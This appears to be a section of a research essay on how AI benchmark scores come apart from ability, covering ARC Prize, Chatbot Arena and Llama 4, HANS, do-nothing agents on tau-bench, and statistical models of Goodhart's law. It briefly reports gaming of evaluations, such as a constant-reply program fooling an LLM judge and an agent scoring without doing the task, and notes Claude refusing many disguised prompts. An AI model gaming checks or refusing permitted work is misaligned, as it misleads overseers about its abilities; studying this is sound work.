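The annual ARC contest grew much larger between 2025 and 2026. The table combines figures from Chollet and colleagues with figures that Faisal reports. The 2026 team and entry counts cover two contests, one for the grid puzzles and one for the games.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Papers submitted | 90 | 708 |
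| Winning score on ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 91.25% |

In 2025 ARC Prize paid more for the best paper ($50,000) than for the best score ($25,000). In 2026 it offered $2 million and awarded nearly $1 million. About $450,000 of that went to Yi-Chia Chen for both scores and papers, and the four teams that passed 85% on the grid puzzles shared a $150,000 bonus. The $700,000 grand prize for the games remains unclaimed.

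ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code before they receive an official score on the private tasks. This spreads good ideas, but it also lets each year's teams start from the previous winners' work on the same kind of puzzle. NVARC's winning 2025 entry, for example, built on the 2024 winner. Much of the remaining work has little to do with reasoning. Frieder had to fit a 176-billion-parameter model onto the contest computer, partly by storing most of its weights in three bits each, and rewrote parts of the software that runs it.

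Companies outside the contest also began to take ARC seriously. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reported ARC scores in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. ARC Prize's results for autumn 2026 also include models from Meta, NVIDIA, DeepSeek and several smaller companies.

These numbers show how much effort ARC attracted, but not how much of the rise in scores was specific to the test. Some of the growth may reflect better coding agents, which make entries much easier to write.

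### Leaked questions and permitted practice

Training on leaked test questions is the crudest way to raise a score. Doing this on purpose generally breaks the rules, but it can also happen by accident when web pages in the training data contain the questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from what they call training on the test task, in which developers use their knowledge of a test to decide how to train a model. For example, a company that expects its model to face multiple-choice exams might train it on thousands of other multiple-choice exams. The researchers don't consider this malpractice, since no test questions leak. NVARC trained on millions of practice samples of this kind, which the contest rules allowed.

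Practice that a benchmark's rules allow can still make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose an older model scores 60% on an exam and a newer one scores 70%. After both receive the same practice, they score 72% and 73%, so most of the original ten-point gap came from the newer model's better preparation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with real models, training each one further on the same amount of data relevant to the test. One of their tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Before the extra training, newer models scored higher than older ones for the same amount of computing. Afterwards, old and new models followed the same relationship between computing and score, according to a summary by the researchers' institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The results also weakened a claim that new abilities appear suddenly as models get larger.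 Models had seemed unable to do well on MMLU until they reached a certain size, but after the extra training their scores began to rise at much smaller sizes.

This is good evidence that the newer models' apparent advantage on this exam came from practice rather than better use of computing. AI could still have been improving, since developers were also using far more computing. Practice may also have given a fairer picture of an older model's knowledge, if the model knew the answers but was unused to the format. For a test of general intelligence, though, the amount of practice matters in itself, because it counts as experience under Chollet's definition.

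Leaderboards differ on whether developers may tune the harness, and ARC Prize's official leaderboard accepts only general-purpose settings. Where the rules permit more than one setup, a company can choose which result to advertise. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI highlighted the score from the provider adapter when it announced GPT-6 Astra, not the much lower score from the standard harness.

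### Choosing among private versions

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, seemed hard to optimise for because it has no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site calculates the models' scores from these votes, using a formula in which each model has a strength π. The probability that model A beats model B is

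**π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))**

A model with a strength of 3 should therefore win three-quarters of its votes against a model with a strength of 1. The site converts strengths to a scale on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

Singh and colleagues combined data from several sources on about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten private versions on the site between January and March. The researchers found none from academic labs.

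Reporting only the best of several versions' scores raises the reported score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten copies of one model whose true score is 1,200, and the limited number of votes gives each measured score a typical error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 1,215, with the extra 15 points due to luck.

The researchers tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where many of them work. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models scoring between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between those.

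LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

LMArena's better argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score soon falls back. It estimates that 50 private tests add only about 11 points once the model has 3,000 votes, and eventually nothing. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, though their paper gives 100 points from ten versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena says they chose the spread of scores in the original simulation arbitrarily. Luck probably adds little in the long run.

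Collecting more votes doesn't remove the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. If visitors to the site preferred one of Meta's 27 versions, they would keep preferring it as the votes accumulated. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But the version that Chatbot Arena voters like best may not be best at anything else.

The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies knew they could test many versions, while LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and any developer could run such tests. On either account, the site allowed these private tests.

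### Training on the Arena's own prompts

Companies with models on the site also receive many of the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Old prompts are useful preparation because visitors often submit the same ones again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Visitors also ask about some subjects more than others. In one public set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer.

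To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere language model identically except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of a small Llama model.

| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
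|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Only the mix of examples changed, which shows how little effort it can take to fit a test. The researchers did not try to find the best settings, so a company could probably gain more.

LMArena objected that the result doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena because ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. However, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data, which is the kind of failure Goodhart's law describes. MMLU is also a narrow check on whether the gains carry over. It is a multiple-choice exam, and better conversation wouldn't necessarily raise scores on it, so some of the improvement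 could still be useful in other conversations.

### Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 is the best-known case of a company entering a model made for the leaderboard. Meta said that "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The version that people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the site, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

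LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

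Meta may not have broken any rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena changed its policy afterwards. In a later interview, reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The article also reports that LeCun had almost nothing to do with the company's language models by then, so his account may be second-hand.

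The difference in rank shows that Arena voters much preferred one version to the other, so the advertised score was of little use for judging the model people could download. It doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at other tasks.

### Different ways for a score to mislead

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. They call the score a proxy for the goal, which is what people actually want.

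**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing the highest score also selects for whatever else affects the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The ten identical copies are an extreme case, because the differences between their scores are entirely due to luck.

In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among people, chess skill correlates with abilities that are useful elsewhere, but Deep Blue's speed put it far outside the range of players for whom that correlation holds.

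In the **causal** case, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy needn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative. Llama 4's long answers may have won votes partly for this reason.

**Adversarial.** Somebody deliberately games the proxy, as the programmers who gave Eugene Goostman its teenage persona did with the Turing test.

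The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More votes or test questions reduce the luck in the first case, but not a chess machine's advantage over people or voters' preference for long answers. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional effects as the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can adjust for the noise. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because they appear suddenly, after the score has worked well for a while.

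### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Some of the best evidence on heavily used benchmarks is more reassuring. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on the same 50,000 test photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested many existing models on them.

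Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. For each point that newer models had gained on the old photographs, they gained slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test, the gains should have been smaller on the new photographs. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the fall to a statistical bias in how the team had selected the new photographs, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained.

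Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, including Recht, found much the same in more than 100 contests on Kaggle, the website that also hosts the ARC contests. Competitors see their scores on one hidden set during the contest, and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors had submitted many entries.

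This is a serious objection to the idea that any popular test soon becomes worthless. It applies most directly to the grid-puzzle contest, where final scores also come from separate puzzles. There are several reasons to be careful about extending it to tests of general intelligence.

The new photographs showed the same kinds of object as the old ones, and the second Kaggle sets came from the same data as the first, so these studies show that a system can still score well on new questions of the same kind. The program that calculates weekdays would too, since it works for any date. Finding out whether a system is generally intelligent requires testing it on other tasks.

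ImageNet is also much larger than most tests of reasoning. For a system that gets 75% right, chance typically shifts the score by about 0.2 percentage points on 50,000 photographs, but by about 4 points on the 120 puzzles that ARC Prize used for its 2025 contest leaderboard. If ten equally good systems made independent errors, the best score would be about 0.3 points too high on ImageNet and about 6 points too high on the puzzles. A separate set for final scoring removes this bias, but many benchmarks don't have one.

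Rankings also tend to be more stable when developers use similar methods. Most of the ImageNet models were neural networks trained on the same photographs, so they tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses. The Brute and DQN differed more in method, and sticky actions reversed their order on the Atari game Asterix. Developers of language models also choose their own training data, so one model may have trained on far more material resembling the test than another.

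ARC Prize's results from October and November 2026 allow a rough comparison between two kinds of task, the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and the games. Four models with scores on both got above 91% on the puzzles and above 97% on the games, and ranked in the same order on each. Five others scored between 57.5% and 81.7% on the puzzles but below 6% on the games, where they ranked in a different order. The top four's results came from provider adapters, which accounts for some of the gap between the groups.

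### Whether a publicised benchmark speeds up AI

Publicity could also affect AI development. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus proposed running new benchmarks on the most general AI systems every year and publicising the results widely. One commenter worried that this would do more harm than good, because people are good at "making numbers go up" and a famous benchmark would drive them to improve AI capabilities faster. The commenter held this view only weakly, but said that at least three other people connected with the research organisation Rethink Priorities shared it. Metaculus called the concern valid and said the project shouldn't go ahead before the consequences had been carefully considered.

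One of ARC Prize's listed goals for 2026 is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI", which is what this commenter feared. It requires contest winners to publish their methods partly to speed up that discovery. ARC Prize argues that open research will help AGI benefit everyone, while the commenter thought faster progress would be bad. They disagree more about whether acceleration is desirable than about whether a prominent benchmark can cause it.

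The objection depends on the gains being useful outside the test. If developers raise their scores by memorising answers or making replies longer, they waste effort but do little to advance AI. The objection is therefore stronger for a benchmark that is hard to hack, because developers can raise the score only by building more capable systems. The 2026 contest produced at least one idea that could help with many long tasks besides games. According to Faisal, in the winning paper Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

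It is hard to tell how much the contests affected the pace of AI. Large companies were already working on memory and reasoning for commercial reasons, and they had far more money than ARC Prize could offer.

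## How scores come apart from the ability they were meant to track

When developers optimise for a benchmark, scores can rise faster than the ability they were meant to track. This weakening of the link between score and ability, called decoupling, can happen without any cheating, and even while the systems really are improving.

### A simple model of a score

Suppose that each system's score S is the sum of two parts:

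**S = C + G**

C is the system's ability, in points on the test. G is its test-specific gain, which might come from memorised questions, shortcuts or practice with the format. Suppose also that the two parts are independent, so knowing a system's ability doesn't help predict its gain, and that each follows a bell curve across systems.

Let r be the spread of G divided by the spread of C, where spread means standard deviation. If C has a spread of 1, then G has a spread of r. The squares of independent spreads add up, so S has a spread of √(1 + r²). S and C vary together only through C, which makes their covariance 1. Dividing the covariance by the two spreads gives

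**correlation of S with C = 1 ÷ √(1 + r²)**

If gains vary half as much as ability, r is 0.5 and the correlation is 1 ÷ √1.25, or 0.89. If they vary twice as much, r is 2 and the correlation is 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45.

| r | Correlation of score with ability | Chance that the higher scorer of two is the abler | Share of an above-average score due to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 85% | 80% |
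| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 65% | 20% |

Suppose each system's score is its ability plus an unrelated part, and r is the spread of that part divided by the spread of ability. A buyer picks the top scorer out of 100 systems whose abilities have a spread of 10 points. If r is 0.5, the winning score will be about 28 points above average, and about 22 of those points will come from ability. If r is 2, the winning score will be about 56 points above average, but only about 11 of those points will come from ability. The top scorer is usually well above average in both parts, and the part that varies more contributes more of the lead. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

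Practice can change how systems rank only if some gain more from it than others. If it gave every system 20 extra points, the more capable system would still score higher. But anyone who compared the scores with a human average would overrate every system by 20 points.

The correlation can also fall when nobody practises harder. If the leading systems become more alike in ability while their gains vary as much as before, r rises. If r starts at 0.5, halving the spread of ability raises it to 1 and lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.71.

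The formula's assumptions are crude. A company rich enough to build a very capable model can also afford to prepare it for tests, so C and G may rise together, which would make the ranking more reliable than the formula suggests. G can also be negative, as it was when the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded models' reasoning. And a bell curve doesn't describe cases like a lookup table that has a perfect score and no ability.

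Nobody can observe the ability directly, so researchers use other evidence to check whether scores still track it. They can change the questions but not the ability needed to answer them, find out what a system without the ability would score, or compare scores on related tests.

### Changing the questions

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, combined several tests of English into a single score. Its creators called it "a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding" (quoted in Raji and colleagues). Little more than a year after its release, systems had outscored non-expert people, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder replacement.

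In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. A system could get this right by understanding the sentence, or by assuming that a second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. In MNLI's training data, that assumption was right in 2,158 of the 2,419 cases where it applied.

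*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to tell these two explanations apart. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs, and the word-matching shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

Google's BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three other models got nearly everything right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have got 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence only swapped who did what to whom. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked.

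The researchers then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data and retrained the models. BERT now did very well on HANS. It had gone from relying heavily on the shortcut to mostly not using it, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

The retrained model's HANS score needs the same scrutiny, because a developer who knows the templates can fit a model to HANS too. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled a few of the missing types well but got 0% on others. BERT's original low score may also have understated its ability. Other researchers had found that it could distinguish subjects from objects, but training on MNLI had rarely required it to do so.

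A technique can raise scores on familiar questions while lowering them on altered ones. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave language models a few worked examples of grammatical tasks. Having the models write out intermediate steps improved their answers to questions like the examples, but often worsened their answers to questions where a shortcut would give the wrong result.

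### Shortcuts that remain in newer models

Current language models can attempt MNLI without special training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight of them after deleting every noun from the questions, which removes much of what a reader needs. They measured the share of above-chance performance each model kept. For example, a model that fell from 90% to 62%, where guessing gets 33%, would have kept about half.

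The share kept by systems that answered without reasoning first was 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a similar test whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), though it answered only 400 questions from each task.

Memorisation does not seem to explain why the models scored higher on MNLI than on ANLI, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. One of the model families, OLMo, has public training data, and a search of it found the source passages for 72% of the questions in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI. If familiarity with the text were helping, the models should have done better on ANLI.

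The researchers also wrote new questions based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some followed MNLI's style, and others left out its usual clues, such as a "not" in contradicting sentences. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style questions than on the others. The opposite happened when they kept the nouns and removed the small words that carry the clues.

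With nothing removed, the models scored between 51% and 78% on ANLI, where guessing gets 33%. They evidently had some of the ability that MNLI was meant to test, even though many of its questions don't require it. A system can score high on a hackable test whether or not it has the ability.

Studies of reasoning have mixed results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo the change. The leading commercial models mostly handled the changes, except that Claude refused many of the prompts. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

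Neither result is strong evidence of whether the original AIME scores were inflated. A model may fail the disguised problem because it can't unscramble the text, even if it can do the maths. A model that succeeds has recovered the original problem, which it may have memorised.

Replacing the content avoids this problem. *MemoReason* (2026) swapped the names and facts in documents for fictitious ones, then asked questions that the documents answered. All nine models did significantly worse when the swap changed the right answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. This suggests that the models had been relying partly on information learned in training about the real people and places. Scores on arithmetic questions fell modestly, by 4.7% to 7.2% for the six models with a significant change.

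*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a larger drop on a graduate economics exam, where an irrelevant distraction lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 percentage points without changing the problems or their answers. If anything, the models rated the altered problems as easier. Irrelevant details mislead people too, so it would help to know how much the same distraction lowers students' scores.

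### Scoring without the ability

The most direct evidence that a test can be passed without the ability it is meant to measure is a system that obviously lacks the ability and passes anyway. Examples include networks that solved RAVEN's matrix puzzles without seeing the grid and a model that resolved Winograd pronouns with the nouns missing. Benchmarks for agents, which give a system a job to do with software tools, can be checked even more simply by scoring a program that does nothing.

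In one part of the τ-bench benchmark, an agent handles requests from airline customers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that a program returning empty replies passed 38% of these tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35%. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right outcome is to leave the booking alone. A program that never does anything therefore gets these requests right without knowing the airline's rules, which an agent would need to know to recognise that a request is impossible.

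Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity, which means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, from outcome validity, which means that the scoring software correctly recognises success. The impossible tickets violate task validity. A coding benchmark violates outcome validity if its checks are too incomplete to catch a faulty repair. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and one could have given full marks to an agent that completed none of the tasks.

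The score an agent gets for doing nothing varies a lot, even within one benchmark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing passes only 5 of the 115 tasks, or about 4%, in the part of τ-bench set in a shop. Anyone reading a τ-bench result therefore needs the do-nothing score for the same part of the test.

Some agents have received marks this way without trying to. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to summarise a chapter. It read the file and stopped without writing anything, but received a perfect score even though the benchmark's check had marked the submission invalid.

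Chatbot benchmarks judged by a language model have had similar problems. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) exploited a weakness in the judge with a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every request. The program's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model.

These results show how a system can earn a score on a benchmark, but not how other systems earned theirs. The GPT-4o agent's 35% could in principle have come entirely from airline tasks that required it to act, in which case it would have been far more useful than the program that beat it.

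### Comparing related tests

If two tests measure the same ability, their scores should agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls this convergent validity and describes a model much like the one above, in which scores share a common signal plus errors specific to each test. If the gains on two tests are independent and equally large relative to ability, the scores correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + r²), which is 0.8 when r is 0.5 and 0.2 when r is 2. Researchers can calculate this correlation from the scores alone.

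The three versions of ARC-AGI are a natural example because all three are supposed to test how well a system learns something new. The table lists four of the models on ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

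Inkling 2 Small is only two points behind GPT-6.2 on the first set of grid puzzles but 97 points behind on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost the same as Inkling on both sets of grid puzzles but far better on the games, so the grid scores could not have predicted that gap.

One explanation is that much of Inkling's skill at grid puzzles is specific to grid puzzles. Another is that its harness may have discarded its reasoning. The same problem was part of the reason GPT-5.6 scored very low on the games despite excellent grid scores. The games also require exploration and memory, which the grid puzzles hardly test, so the scores might differ because the tests measure partly different abilities.

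Most models on the full list that scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 also did very well on the games, so the tests seem to measure something in common. However, more favourable harnesses may explain some of that agreement.

### Humanity's First Exam

A single score can also hide how reliably a system uses an ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

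The Google researchers collected six answers to each question from 18 models. From these they calculated the usual single-try score and the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all.

| Model | One try | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
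| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, under which one wrong answer fails a group of 16. Some drop is inevitable under that rule. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly and at random, its 97.8% would have fallen to 0.978^16, or about 70%. It scored much higher than that because it kept missing the same few questions.

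Those questions were rarely in the same group. When one of the top 12 models made an error in a group, it usually missed only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that couldn't count objects should have failed all four questions in a counting group. The models seem to have had the skills but applied them unreliably, so the single-try score was a roughly accurate measure of their ability but overstated how consistently they would use it.

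About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. People found the visual questions easiest and had more trouble with mathematics and language, but the opposite was true of the models. A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly count mugs, but that inference is much less safe for a model. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given, for example by giving the standard answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed a key detail.

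The results probably exaggerate how often these models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The researchers also have no human score for the stricter measure. People got 90.8% of the original questions (one per group) right on one attempt, without tools such as calculators. That is lower than the leading models' single-try scores, and people who had to give 16 answers would surely make some mistakes too.

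### Humanity's Last Exam

The name of Kelly and colleagues' test plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions released in January 2025. The leading models of the time answered fewer than 10% correctly. Ten months later, Google reported a score of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

People disagree about how to interpret this rise. Kelly and colleagues group the exam with tests of a specialised "ceiling", the hardest problems a model can solve. Such tests provide little information about how reliably a model does ordinary things. Some of the official answers are also disputed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that presents the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely to be wrong.

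If that estimate is correct, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score only about 70% on them. A rise from 10% to 40% could still be mostly real progress, since many questions are marked correctly. But a model could score above about 70% only by reproducing mistakes in the answer key, so a higher score would be evidence that it had seen the key or learned the same errors from faulty sources.

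### What benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark makers don't run the checks that would expose these problems. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, only 35.2% came with a comparison to other tests of similar abilities, and 32.4% with a human score. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so for most of the rest a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

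At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on data chosen for convenience, and 38.2% reused material from human exams or other existing sources. Reused material can bring in unintended features. Students sit the AIME without calculators, for example, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

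They recommend including reworded versions of the same question and separately testing the other skills a question requires. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer may come from a failure in any of the three. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but object to treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general. They also note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the old ones had leaked into training data.

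The review covers only papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. A paper that omits a comparison may still describe a good test, but readers have less reason to believe it does.

Saxon and colleagues would have companies decide whether to deploy a system by testing it for specific failures, using their own rules and simulated customers, rather than by measuring its general abilities. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline didn't offer. A Canadian court held the airline liable. They presume that the chatbot ran on a GPT model, and note that GPT-3.5 scored near the top on a huge range of general benchmarks at the time.

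This is sensible advice for an airline choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a system is generally intelligent. A specific test can also fail in the same way as a general one. The airline part of τ-bench has simulated customers and written rules, much as Saxon and colleagues recommend, yet a program that did nothing scored 38% on it.

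## Whether larger test suites solve the problem

The main argument for testing AI on large suites is that fitting a system to hundreds of unrelated tests takes far more work than fitting it to one set of grid puzzles or one airline benchmark. With enough tests, building a system that is good at all of them should take less work than fitting a system to each test separately.

### When specialising stops paying

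Suppose fitting a system to one test costs *c*, so fitting it to *k* tests costs *kc*. A general method costs *F* once, plus a smaller amount *e* per test for jobs such as connecting it to the test's software. The general method is cheaper when *F* + *ke* is less than *kc*, which happens when

**k > F ÷ (c − e)**

If *F* is 90, *c* is 1 and *e* is 0.1, the threshold is 90 ÷ 0.9, or 100 tests. For a suite of 20 tests, specialising takes 20 units of resources and the general method takes 92. For 500 tests, specialising takes 500 and the general method takes 140.

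The argument holds only if somebody knows how to build the general method. In 1997 nobody did, so the only way to raise a score on a suite of any size was to specialise. Companies that sell language models have since paid *F*, the cost of building the general method, for commercial reasons, so an extra benchmark costs them only *e*.

Specialising has become easier too. If a coding agent can write a solver for a new test, *c* might fall to 0.2, which would raise the threshold from 100 tests to 900. The tests also have to differ substantially from one another. A hundred multiple-choice exams are closer to one test than to a hundred, because the same preparation helps with all of them.

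### Averaging over many tests

A large suite can also help by averaging out the flaws of individual tests. In the one-test model, a score is the sum of ability and test-specific gain, and *r* is the spread of the gains divided by the spread of ability. If a system's gains on different tests are unrelated, they partly cancel in the average. The variance of the average gain over *k* tests is *r*²/*k*, so

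**correlation of average score with ability = 1 ÷ √(1 + r²/k)**

When gains vary twice as much as ability, a single score correlates with ability at only 0.45, while the average of 25 tests correlates at 1 ÷ √(1 + 4/25), or 0.93. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* similarly argues for using many benchmarks because the law of large numbers should improve the estimate even if each benchmark has problems.

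Gains that a system carries from one test to the next don't cancel. Let *s* be the share of the gains' variance that is common to all the tests. Averaging reduces only the remainder, and the correlation becomes

**1 ÷ √(1 + r²(s + (1 − s)/k))**

With *r* at 2 and *s* at 0.5, this can never exceed 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.58, however many tests there are.

| Tests averaged | Correlation if gains are independent | Correlation if half their variance is shared |
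|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

Some preparation raises scores on many tests at once, as practice with multiple-choice questions does. If language models grade the answers and score long ones higher, a wordy model gains on every test they grade.

The harness can have a similar effect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 benchmarks, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between systems, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left. Among eight models in the same harness, the first component captured 73.7% of the variance. Across all 16 combinations, it captured 67.1%, and a second component, which the paper attributes to the harness, captured 10.1%. Some of the harness's effect may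 reflect real ability, as it did when models could keep their reasoning in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Either way, running more benchmarks in the same harness won't average the effect out.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard for open models. The submitter's identity explained about 9% of the variance that mattered for ranking, more than the model's architecture did. This shows that scores on several benchmarks can depend on who prepared the model, though it doesn't prove gaming, because submitters also differ in how they train and document their models.

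Other gains are specific to one test, and those do average out across a larger suite. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) ranked models on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, and the rankings differed noticeably. They agreed much better once every model had been trained for the task. Part of the original difference evidently arose because some models were more familiar with one set than the other.

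### A program that recognises the test

The main objection to relying on size is that a dispatcher, which sends each test to a module built for it, can pass any finite suite whose tests are public. Developers could combine the weekday program, the Perl program for number series and a chess engine, then add a module for each remaining test. The resulting system would pass the whole suite but fail a new test because it has no module for it.

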